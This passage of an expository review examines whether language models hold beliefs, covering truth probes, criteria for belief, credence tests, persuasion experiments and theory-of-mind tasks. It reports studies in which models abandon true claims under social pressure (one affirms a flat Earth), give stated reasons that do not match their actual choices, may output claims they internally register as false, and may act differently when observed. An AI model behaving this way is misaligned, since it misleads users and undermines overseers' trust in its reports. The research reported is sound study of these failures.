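Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built an early truth probe in 2023. Their classifier was a small neural network, not a linear one, but it also worked from activations. They wrote or generated about 6,000 statements on six topics, including animals, cities and inventions, then trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that they compared five layers in each of two models with about seven billion weights. The probes did well on topics left out of training, which suggested that they had found something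 more general than facts about a particular topic.

Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, pairs each statement with its opposite, such as "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is not flat". If a model represents one as true, it should represent the other as false, so the two scores should add up to 1 and lie far apart. Training minimises a penalty on the two scores, p₊ and p₋:

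penalty = (1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1 but incur a penalty of 0.4² = 0.16, while scores of 0.99 and 0.01 incur only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the scores towards 0 and 1 however confident the model is, so they cannot be its degrees of belief. The method often labelled more than 80% of statements correctly, but only 62.1% on GPT-J, the one model in the study with the same basic design as today's chatbots.

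In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both methods on Meta's LLaMA 30B. Probes like Azaria and Mitchell's labelled 81–83% of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing.

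The toy example shows how a probe can do worse than chance. Suppose the first activation measures how closely texts associate the two things a sentence names, and only the second measures truth. In sentences without "not", the two activations rise and fall together, so the probe relies on both. But "The Earth does not orbit the Sun" names two closely associated things and is false, which gives h = (2, 0) and a score of sigmoid(1.5) ≈ 0.82. "The Earth does not orbit Jupiter" is true but gives h = (0, 1) and a score of about 0.18, so the probe gets both wrong. If researchers add the negated sentences to the training data, the true statements average (1, 1) and the false ones (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so the probe no longer relies on association.

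Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on real models, using all the unnegated statements and 550 negated ones about companies, but accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to 53–60%. Contrast-consistent search did no better, at 50–57%. Its last-layer probes gave average scores of 0.968 to statements without "not" and 0.035 to statements with "not", although only about half of each group were true. The probes had learned to detect negation, which satisfies the penalty almost perfectly.

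Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that better data would not completely solve the problem. Researchers can label a statement only if they are sure whether it is true, so their training sets consist of uncontroversial facts. On these sets, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being commonly believed, appearing in textbooks, or being true and easy to verify online. A probe that tracked any of these would pass the test. Researchers can rule out some of the alternatives by adding popular misconceptions, which are widely believed and false, but people often dispute the truth of the statements that would rule out others. Logical consistency does not single out truth either. The probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is not both add up to 1, just as the probabilities that it is true and that it is not true do.

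Even an accurate probe might not reveal the model's own view. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of whatever an always-wrong uncle says. The forecasts are accurate, but the uncle does not believe them or use them when he buys shares. Similarly, training rewards a probe for finding information about truth in the model's activations, whether or not the model uses that information.

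In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tried to address some of these worries. They wrote simple statements that a model was very likely to understand, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and made negated and compound versions. The negated statements helped them check that a probe for truth was not merely detecting likely text. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates France as the most likely country, which makes the statement false. Across their negated city statements, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.63.

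Marks and Tegmark looked for where a model might store a judgement of whether a statement is true. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two examples of statements labelled true or false, then had it label the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and copied activations one position at a time from the true version into the false one. The model shifted towards answering "TRUE" when they copied the activations for the city's name, as one would expect, but also when they copied those for the statement's last word or the full stop after it. The model has processed the whole statement by those last two positions, so they are a plausible place for it to store a judgement. Marks and Tegmark also found directions in the activations along which edits made a model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false.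 This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the model's answer depends on the internal state being edited.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein drew on these successes and failures to propose four criteria for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to some degree, and the more fully it meets all four, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief. They doubt that it helps to say a model believes anything if it has no such state.

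Accuracy requires the probe's outputs to be mostly true about things the model should know. Beliefs are meant to help explain why a model succeeds, and false ones would seldom do that. Someone interpreting an unknown language similarly assumes that its speakers are mostly right, and starts with simple matters such as whether it is raining. The contrast-consistent probes on LLaMA 30B failed this criterion because they were barely better than chance. The criterion can be unfair in unusual cases. A model trained only on Ptolemaic astronomy would be wrong about the solar system, although its view would be reasonable given its evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but reasonableness is much harder to test than truth. They allow that it may be the better standard for models trained on specially made text.

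Coherence requires a probe's scores to be logically consistent. If the probe scores "The Earth orbits the Sun" as true, it should score the negation as false. It should also score compounds such as "The Earth orbits the Sun and Paris is in France" consistently with their parts. Statements that mean the same thing, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", should get the same score. Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe was accurate on plain statements but failed this criterion when Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not".

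Uniformity requires one decoding method to work on every subject. Marks and Tegmark found a failure in LLaMA-2-13B, where true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction to those of the form "x is smaller than y". A probe trained on one set would reverse the labels on the other. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, both sets separated in the same direction, which suggests that bigger models develop a more general representation. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity partly for practical reasons. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in a sense, but nobody could use a probe trained on geography to find out what it believed about medicine.

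To meet the use criterion, a model must rely on the state when it produces its output, in the way people rely on beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should stop recommending the umbrella and perhaps suggest the newspaper. If it still recommends the umbrella for the same reason, the probe has found information that the model does not use. Use is the hardest criterion to test because what a model does depends on more than what it believes. For example, an honest speaker and a liar can both rely on the same true belief but say different things.

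### What newer experiments have found

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four criteria, with fairly favourable results. They used linear probes on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer revises, and on single attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering their activations along a probe's direction reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was moderate. On uniformity, they found truth directions that stayed consistent across subjects when they trained the probes on diverse data. The results for attention heads were especially encouraging. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) had also found that probes on attention heads consistently did better than probes on whole layers. Mendozza and Søgaard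 conclude that models can have attitudes to propositions according to some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which defines belief by its causal role.

The result for uniformity depends on how the probes were trained. Diverse data can help, as it did in the toy example, by making features that only sometimes accompany truth cancel out. But a classifier with thousands of activations as inputs might also combine separate features, such as one for cities and another for arithmetic, into a single direction that works for both. Testing the direction on a subject absent from training would help distinguish these possibilities.

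The steering result bears most directly on belief because it is evidence of use. To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of w to its activations as it runs. In the toy example, subtracting w from the activations for "The Earth orbits the Sun" turns (2, 1) into (0, 0), and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.08. That fall follows from arithmetic alone, so it is not evidence about the model. Steering is evidence of use only if the model also answers differently or gives different advice.

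If steering changes a model's behaviour, the change still has to come from the right cause to be evidence of a belief. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied Llama 3.2 as it estimated the parameters of a normal distribution from samples in its prompt. The model represented its estimates along curved surfaces in its activation space. Steering in a straight line pushed the activations off these surfaces and changed several things at once, while methods that followed the curve avoided this. A linear edit meant to make a model doubt that the Earth orbits the Sun might similarly put the network in a state that it never reaches by itself. Its answers might then change because the edit disrupted its processing in general, not because it changed a belief. Steering is more convincing evidence if it changes only the answers that depend on the edited claim.

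Steering can also fail for reasons unrelated to belief. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave models sequences of symbols produced by a process with hidden states. Someone who sees only the symbols can assign a probability to each hidden state, and this set of probabilities is called a belief state. Two belief states can agree about the next symbol and disagree about later ones. The experiment edited activations to change the belief state without changing the probabilities of the next symbol. Edits in the second half of the network generally lasted into later layers, but after earlier edits the network often restored the original values, which is called self-repair. This pattern appeared in every family of models except Gemma. Steering may therefore have no effect because the model recomputed the state, not because it doesn't use it. The networks also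 carried information that made no difference to the next symbol, which bears on the sceptical claim that a network models only which word comes next. However, this information was about an artificial process in the prompt, and it may still serve to predict later symbols.

Coherence remains the weakest point. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models from four families on true and false statements that they had altered. They added typos, negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and put them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. Earlier work had mostly trained a probe on ordinary statements and tried it on unusual ones, so a failure might have come from the probe rather than the model. Haller and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the altered statements to find out whether the model's activations still separated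 true from false at all.

The separation between true and false statements weakened in every model tested. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement ranks above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 on plain statements, but its scores fell as the wording became less like ordinary text, even for questions it answered correctly in their standard form. Larger models were no more robust. Some of the loss may come from the model failing to understand garbled sentences, just as an astronomer could misread a sentence full of typos and still believe that the Earth orbits the Sun. That explanation is less plausible for a clean translation. If a state represents "The Earth orbits the Sun" as true but not its French equivalent, it is closer to an attitude towards a sentence than towards a proposition.

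A linear probe can fail even when the model has the information. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested probes on DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, as it worked on multiple-choice questions. A linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, while an attention probe, which can combine activations from many tokens, was right 87.98% of the time. A more powerful probe might learn to answer the questions itself, so the paper also tested an identical probe trained on random labels, which scored only 28.24%. The information was therefore already in the activations, but not in a form that the linear probe could extract.

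*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that separated true statements from lies with 94% accuracy using layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. In later layers, that information either disappears or stops being linearly separable. A model may therefore distinguish a true claim from a false one in its middle layers and still output the false one. This fits the ordinary idea that someone can believe one thing and say another, but it could equally mean that the model computes something about truth and then makes little use of it.

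### Is evidence from inside a model enough?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that all this work focuses on the wrong thing, or at least focuses too narrowly. They compare it to studying how birds fly by examining single feathers, when you need to watch birds fly before you can tell what a feather contributes. They want researchers to begin with what models do in a wide range of conversations and settings, varying the prompts, the available tools and how much of the earlier conversation the model is given.

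Friedman and Duede argue in part that researchers find the concepts they look for. In studies of Othello-playing networks, the results depended heavily on whether researchers classified the state of the game by colour or by whose turn it was. Someone who probes for truth may likewise miss the concept that the network uses. They also mention *Truth is Universal* (2024), which argues that models have two truth-related directions. One separates true from false statements in general, and the other depends on whether a statement is negated, much like association in the toy example. Friedman and Duede think a whole direction for truth that was seldom used would be quite unlike human belief. This objection seems weak, since a machine's beliefs could work differently from human ones, and the general direction could still play the role of belief even if there is a second one.

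Their main objection is that probes cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. The navigator who treats the sky as a turning sphere accepts that picture without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she does, has to be fairly coherent and can extend across several subjects, so a state like hers could also meet the criteria for belief. But a belief stays much the same across tasks and responds to evidence, while acceptance varies with what is practical. A probe trained on isolated sentences labeled "true" and "false" cannot detect this difference, which shows up when circumstances change.

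Some evidence supports this worry. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) showed in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that whether a probe classifies a sentence as true can depend on the sentences before it. A believer should respond to new information, so this is not a defect in itself. But the probe might be detecting what is true according to the text so far, including premises the text only supposes for the sake of argument.

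Other evidence suggests that probes are less coarse than Friedman and Duede fear. In Sturgeon and colleagues' role-play experiments, the model's answers changed but the probe's scores hardly did. The stable scores are a reason to think that the model was playing a role, though its answers alone could have suggested that it had changed its mind. The result would have meant little without different personas to compare.

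Behavioural evidence also has limits. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that no prompt can reveal what a model really thinks independently of the conversation, because every prompt also gives the model information about what kind of reply to produce. Friedman and Duede accept that models can misdescribe their own working and may behave differently when they detect that someone is observing them. They also accept that researchers should keep studying activations, but object to treating them as the whole story or the largest part of it. Their disagreement with Herrmann and Levinstein is therefore smaller than it first looks. The four criteria already require some behavioural evidence, because nobody can test for use without observing what a model does. The objection applies most strongly to probes that have passed only a test of accuracy, and to steering experiments where the only behaviour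 is answering "true" or "false".

An experiment based on the navigator example could combine the two kinds of evidence. Researchers could give a model a navigation problem that treats the Sun as circling the Earth, and track the truth score of that claim while the model works. In some versions they would change the practical stakes, for example by making speed matter more than accuracy, and in others they would add evidence about which body really moves. If the score changed with the demands of the task, the state would look more like acceptance. The case for belief would be much stronger if the score changed only with the evidence, and if steering the state altered the model's explanations as well as its labels. Friedman and Duede warn that designing suitable data for such a test would be a research project in its own right.

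## Does a model act on its beliefs and keep them?

A doctor who believes that a patient probably has kidney disease will order a test, give a high probability if a colleague asks for one, and accept a bet on the diagnosis at good odds. An hour later she will still believe it, unless she has learned something new. Researchers can check whether a language model behaves like this without looking at its activations. The results matter most to interpretationists, who identify beliefs by how well they explain behaviour, but on any theory a belief should guide more than one answer and last longer than one reply.

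### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models in three settings. In the first, the model read a patient's details from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about two versions of a social-science experiment and predicted which would produce the higher average result. Each setting had 500 cases, with 16 separate prompts per case.

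Three prompts asked how likely the event was, as a number, as a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a range. The other thirteen asked for a decision. One of these left the terms to the model, and the other twelve specified them in one of three ways:

- **Threshold:** screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- **Bet:** gain 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not.
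- **Costs:** missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one.

The right decision is the same in all three versions. If the probability of disease is p, the expected gain from the bet is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above 1/3. The expected cost of not screening, 2p, also exceeds the expected cost of screening, 1 − p, when p is above 1/3. Other prompts used thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%, with matching bets and costs.

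Smolin and Wilder then supposed that one hidden number, z, lay behind all sixteen answers about a case. They interpret z, which runs from 0 to 1, as the model's degree of belief. They estimated it from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. With a complicated enough formula, a single number could encode any pattern of answers at all, so they required a higher z always to make the model more likely to act. The formula that covers all three kinds of decision is:

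logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β[logit z − logit τ], where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Pr(a = 1 | z) is the probability that the model acts, for example by recommending a test, and τ is the threshold. The logit function is the inverse of the sigmoid function that probes use. A positive α means the model leans towards acting in general, and β measures how sharply its choices change as z passes the threshold.

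In an invented example, α = 0, β = 4 and τ = 1/3, so logit τ ≈ −0.693. If z = 0.3, then logit z ≈ −0.847 and the right-hand side is 4 × (−0.847 + 0.693) ≈ −0.62. The sigmoid of that is about 0.35, so the model recommends a test about 35% of the time. If z = 0.5, then logit z = 0, the right-hand side is about 2.77, and the model recommends a test about 94% of the time. With β = 1, the two probabilities would be about 46% and 67%, so the model's degree of belief would affect its recommendations much less.

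For the most capable models, one hidden number per case predicted the answers well. Smolin and Wilder predicted the thirteen decisions from the three likelihood answers, and then the likelihood answers from the decisions. The concordance (the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order) was about 0.8 to 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5. The predictions also accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers (R²). Weaker models scored much lower on both measures. Using two hidden numbers per case or a more flexible formula did not improve the predictions, which suggests that one number was enough.

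Smolin and Wilder could also fit the formula to two of the three kinds of decision and predict the third, or fit it to two settings and predict the other. The predictions stayed accurate for the best models but became much worse for weaker ones. Weaker models were also more easily swayed by wording, and often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in other terms. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models have degrees of belief that are not quite probabilities, though the effect might instead be aversion to risk. The strongest models showed little of this effect. Their answer to a direct request for a probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers together.

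Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that models believe anything. After all, a kidney-risk calculator with a screening rule attached would pass the medical part of the test. In a blog post about this line of research, Wilder agrees that predictability is not enough. Like the interpretationists, he wants the predictions to come from treating the system as at least somewhat rational. The best models come closer to this than the calculator, because the same formula works for patients, werewolves and experiments, while the calculator handles only patients.

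The test was also easy in some ways. Every prompt included an instruction to write out the reasoning first, so the model could estimate a probability and compare it with the threshold before answering. For twelve of the thirteen decisions, the terms were given, so the model was mostly applying its estimate to a goal that someone else had set. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model would use the same belief in the middle of a long task, when nobody had asked about it. Smolin and Wilder say the next step is to study tasks that go beyond a single decision.

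They also tested how much of a belief forms during reasoning. They had two mid-level models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each of 30 cases per setting five times without settling on a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. In a further test, answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers that followed another, though usually less well than answers that followed the same reasoning. The model's weights thus seem to supply a shared starting point, and part of the final opinion depends on the reasoning the model happens to produce in that conversation.

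### Stated reasons and actual reasons

Capable models can report fairly accurately how likely they think something is, but they report less accurately why they made a choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and neither option was better on all of them. The model had to pick an option and name the attribute that mattered most.

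Freedman and Toni used each model's choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave to each attribute. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight times the difference between the two options' ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that efficacy has a weight of 1.2, safety 0.9 and adherence 0.4. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy, two levels better on safety and two levels worse on adherence, and the drugs tie on the fourth attribute. The contributions are 1.2, 1.8 and −0.8, for a total of 2.2, so the model should choose drug A about 90% of the time. Safety contributes most, so if the model chooses A and says that efficacy was decisive, its stated reason doesn't match the one its other choices suggest.

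On 100 new problems per theme, the estimated weights predicted the model's choice 80.4% of the time, but the model named the attribute with the largest estimated contribution only 61.0% of the time. This second rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini on policy with extended reasoning. Extended reasoning raised the rate for the GPT-5 and Qwen models in all three themes and lowered it for Ministral. The stated reasons were not arbitrary, since models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging.

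The 61% figure may understate how accurate the models' reports are. Freedman and Toni treat the weights as a reconstruction of how a model decides, not a direct reading, and the reconstruction could easily pick the wrong attribute when two contribute almost equally. They conclude that models have "superficial belief", meaning priorities that are regular enough to predict a model's choices but that the model can only partly put into words. This is compatible with what Smolin and Wilder found, because a model could be right about how likely a drug is to help and wrong about which of the drug's features made it choose that drug.

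### Probabilities that do not add up

Credences should obey the rules of probability. If the astronomer from the earlier examples has a credence of 0.75 that a faint object orbits a distant star, her credence that it doesn't should be 0.25. If it were 0.40 instead, she would be willing to pay $0.75 for a ticket that pays $1 if the object orbits the star and $0.40 for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one of the tickets would win, so she would spend $1.15 to get back $1.

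Freedman and Toni cite their earlier work, in which language models could not report credences that satisfied the basic axioms of probability. Smolin and Wilder cite similar findings by Zhu and Griffiths and by Chen and colleagues. They also cite a study by Pal and colleagues in which models' stated confidence did not match their actions.

These findings are consistent with a single z predicting all sixteen answers, because all sixteen prompts concerned the same event. None of them asked how likely it was that the patient did not have kidney disease, or that two things were both true. A model could therefore do well on the test and still give a claim a probability of 0.75 and its opposite 0.40. The evidence supports something that works like a rough degree of belief about one question at a time, but it does not show that a model's degrees of belief are consistent with one another. The same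 issue arises with models' preferences, which the preprint *Incoherent Values?* found are not yet fully coherent.

### Giving way under pressure

People hold some beliefs more firmly than others. Someone who hears that a friend has moved out of Germany updates her view, but she would not give up "2 + 2 = 4" just because she lost an argument about it. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) calls the second kind core beliefs. People protect a core belief even when they cannot answer the case against it, because so much else depends on it. Wittgenstein's example was "I have hands".

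Sokol and colleagues tried to talk models out of five claims: that the Earth is not flat, that the Apollo Moon landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4. Each conversation began with a false statement, which the model rejected. The researchers then applied four kinds of pressure:

- **Epistemic:** they argued that the model only repeats training data it has no way of checking.
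- **Relational:** they asked it to show trust, as a friend or partner, by accepting the user's view.
- **Concession exploitation:** they used its earlier admissions to demand larger ones.
- **Meta-argumentative:** they criticised the way it argued, for example by calling its replies a predictable way of avoiding commitment.

None of this was evidence about the Earth, the Moon or arithmetic. All eight models tested in October 2025 still gave way, usually within three to eight turns, and relational pressure was enough to make each of them do so. In one conversation, a DeepSeek model agreed to stop hiding behind its training data and said that the Earth is flat.

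Successive versions of *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* seem to give conflicting results for the eight newer models tested in February 2026. In the supplement to the March preprint, Sokol and colleagues reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted on all five claims. GPT-5.2 did not give way in any of its 65 turns. But in the March abstract they wrote that the improved models "still failed under pressure", and in the later version they got every model to give way.

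The most likely explanation is that the researchers added stronger challenges. In the later version, Sokol and colleagues told models that had resisted that a system that cannot verify its own reasoning has no grounds for rejecting any claim. If that failed, they attacked the model's style of argument. The turn counts fit this explanation, since 65 turns over five claims is 13 per claim, while the later conversations had up to 20. One failure in the March supplement could also explain the abstract's wording. When given a "friendly" personality, GPT-5.2 eventually withdrew its view that the Moon landings happened and gave 50% as a way of withholding judgement.

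Every model gave way, but Sokol and colleagues counted suspending judgement as giving way, and one failure in five conversations was enough. GPT-5.2 with a friendly personality, for example, never said that the landings were fake. The results show that each model can be made to withdraw these claims, but not how often this happens. Gemini 3 Pro stated that evolution is false, then took it back when the user pressed it to say so again. This recovery would be hard to explain if training had simply replaced one belief with another, but we would expect it if the model had been playing along.

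It is also unclear whether the models' beliefs changed or only their answers. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to treat the false claim as a mere hypothesis and excluded answers that openly did so, but they accept that a model might have gone along with the user without saying so. As in Sturgeon and colleagues' role-play experiments, the answers may have changed much more than the model's internal representation of the claim. Sokol and colleagues suggest examining that representation when the model gives way. At its default settings, GPT-5.2 offered to reason from a flat Earth as a premise for the conversation but would not affirm it as a fact, much as the navigator accepts a turning sky that she doesn't believe in.

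Persuasion works faster on small models. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?*, tested different persuasive strategies on six models, using questions about general facts, medicine and social bias. The smallest, Llama 3.2-3B, made 82.5% of its changes of position after the first persuasive message. Asking models to state their confidence made them change position sooner. A stated probability can be a good measure of what a capable model believes, but asking for one may also make that belief less stable.

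Huang and colleagues also trained models to resist. Robustness reached 98.6% for GPT-4o-mini and rose from 35.7% to 79.3% for Mistral 7B, but Llama models stayed below 14% even after training on their own failures. Such resistance is not necessarily a sign of belief, because a model that had learned never to back down would hold on to its errors just as firmly. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a better standard, that a model should not defer to the user more often when it is confident than when it is unsure. Both a stubborn model and a deferential one could meet this standard.

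### Changing without pressure

A model's positions can also shift when nobody is attacking them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a task. Some models discussed moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed its stated position on 54.7% of the questions, and on 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with information. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated position on 24.9% and 27.2%, respectively.

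After only reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of questions about issues such as gun control and abortion, and GPT-5 did so on 13.5%. When models did their own research on the web instead, they changed their positions on between 1.7% (GPT-5) and 10.8% of questions. GPT-5's low figure suggests that random variation between answers explains little of its shift after reading.

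Geng and colleagues measured changes in models' actions as well as in their statements. For example, a model that had said whether it supported a ban on single-use plastics might have to choose which utensils to order. After debates, Claude 4 Sonnet's actions changed on 40.0% of questions, compared with 24.9% for its statements, while GPT-5's actions changed less than its statements did. Statements tended to change early in a conversation, and actions changed more as it went on.

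Most of these questions have no agreed answer, and a reasonable person might well change her mind about a moral dilemma after ten rounds of discussion. These shifts are therefore weaker evidence against belief than giving up arithmetic would be. They are stronger evidence when what a model says and what it does do not change together, because a belief is supposed to explain both.

A simpler kind of instability appears when a model has to remember a choice it hasn't stated. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, models played a game like twenty questions, in which they secretly chose a target and answered yes or no to the user's guesses. The target shifted from turn to turn unless the researchers wrote it into the conversation. This suggests that a model is poor at keeping a commitment that it has neither learned in training nor written down. However, a secret choice is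 closer to an intention than to a belief about the world, and training doesn't support any one target the way it supports "The Earth orbits the Sun".

### People are inconsistent too

People contradict themselves, change their answers when a question is reframed and misjudge probabilities. Smolin and Wilder point out that every kind of incoherence that critics have found in language models also occurs in humans. If inconsistency were enough to rule out belief, people would have no beliefs either. This reply defeats the general objection, but it doesn't show that models are consistent enough to have any particular belief. If a person's view of the Moon landings depended on whether she was in a friendly mood, there would be good reason to doubt that she had a view about them.

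People also often act inconsistently while keeping the belief. Geng and colleagues note that people can say or do things that don't match what they believe because they find a question intrusive or want to look good. A guest who agrees with her host that the moon landings were faked may only want to avoid an argument. Models that give way may be doing something similar, since post-training rewards answers that people like. But their answers would then be insincere, which is possible only if the models have some more stable state that the answers misrepresent. For the most capable models, the sixteen-question results are some evidence of such a state, at least within a single reply.

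Human firmness is not always a good model either. Sokol and colleagues cite research in which people protect their core beliefs with rationalisations and invented excuses. In the researchers' own conversations with models, the models kept a claim while they could rebut objections to it and withdrew it when they no longer could. Withdrawing a claim for that reason could be a virtue on a disputed question, but it is a fault when the claim is that 2 + 2 = 4, because an unanswered argument about the nature of knowledge is no reason to doubt arithmetic.

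Sokol and colleagues did not test people on the same twenty turns, so we don't know how people would respond. They predict that people would more often admit that they had no answer and keep the belief anyway, which no model did at the point of giving way. They also expect that people who changed their minds would do so by different routes, whereas the same route worked on one model after another. If people gave way as often and as uniformly as the models, giving way in these conversations would be little evidence about whether a model has core beliefs.

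## Can a model track what someone else wrongly believes?

A system with no firm beliefs of its own might still be good at working out what people believe. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states "theory of mind". They often test it in children with a story about someone who is mistaken, and AI researchers now give the same kind of story to language models.

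### The false-belief task

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the classic version of the test in 1983. Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard, and Maxi leaves for the playground. While he is out, his mother moves the chocolate to a green cupboard. The test question is where Maxi will look for it when he comes home. The correct answer is the blue cupboard, because he doesn't know that his mother has moved it.

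The story works as a test only because Maxi is wrong. If his mother had left the chocolate in the blue cupboard, a child who knew nothing about minds could still predict that he would look there, just from knowing where the chocolate was. Bloom and German (2000) explain that the same problem arises when researchers ask whether animals attribute beliefs to each other. When Maxi's belief is false, the chocolate is in one cupboard and he thinks it is in the other, so the child's answer shows whether the child is using the chocolate's location or Maxi's belief.

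A wrong answer could also come from inattention or a poor memory, so researchers add control questions. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, acted out a version with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks:

- Where will Sally look for her marble? (In the basket.)
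- Where is the marble really? (In the box.)
- Where was the marble in the beginning? (In the basket.)

A child who says "the basket" to the first question because she missed the move will get the second one wrong. A child who says "the box" to the first question but gets the other two right has followed the story but is ignoring what Sally thinks. Baron-Cohen and colleagues also ran the story again with the marble ending up in the experimenter's pocket, to make sure that children who failed were pointing to the marble and not just to the box out of habit. Of 27 typically developing children, who were about four and a half on average, 23 passed both times.

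In Wimmer and Perner's original sample, none of the three-year-olds answered correctly, compared with 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined 178 studies and found the same trend. Children aged two and a half were wrong more than 80% of the time. They were right half the time at about three years and eight months, and reliably did better than chance from the age of four. The younger children consistently chose the place where the object really was, so they were not guessing. Results differed little whether the experimenter asked where Maxi would look, what he would think or what he would say.

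Psychologists still argue about what the task measures. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) review experiments that record infants' spontaneous reactions without asking them anything, and conclude that children in their second year can already attribute false beliefs. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) discuss contrary evidence that older children give puzzling answers to stories in which the character's belief is true. Some sceptics infer from this that even four-year-olds pass the false-belief version by following a simpler rule. The possibility of passing by a simpler rule also turned out to be important for language models.

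### GPT-4 passes, and a transparent bag causes trouble

Wimmer and Perner's story and its many variants are widely available online, so a language model may have learned the answers in training. Michal Kosinski tried to avoid this by having a research assistant, who did not know his hypothesis, write forty new false-belief tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes this result and two others from the same period. Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief stories, but their tests came from published work that the model had probably seen in training. Chen and colleagues wrote a new set of tests, on which GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people.

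Tomer Ullman objected that even a new story can follow an old pattern. In one familiar task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the right answer is that she believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an earlier model than GPT-4, often passed the original task but still attributed a false belief to the person in the altered version. In another alteration, the person could not read the label. Ullman concluded that these models probably do not have theory of mind.

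Three-year-olds answer with what is really in the bag and ignore what the person thinks. GPT-3.5 made the opposite mistake by giving the person a false belief she had no reason to hold, as if it had matched the story to a familiar type and supplied the usual ending.

Pi and colleagues suggested, more charitably, that a model that has never seen anything may understand how beliefs depend on evidence but not realise that people can see inside a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared when the story stated this explicitly. The explanation is plausible for the bag, but the experiment doesn't completely settle the matter, because the added sentence also makes the story less like the familiar one. A model that relied on resemblance might therefore improve too.

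### Forty-one models and 192 stories

Early studies often tested only one or two commercial models, whose size and training data were secret. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, instead tested 41 models that anyone can download, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. They used 12 scenarios in which one character puts something in a starting place, such as a box, and another moves it to an end place, such as a basket. Each scenario had 16 versions, which varied four things:

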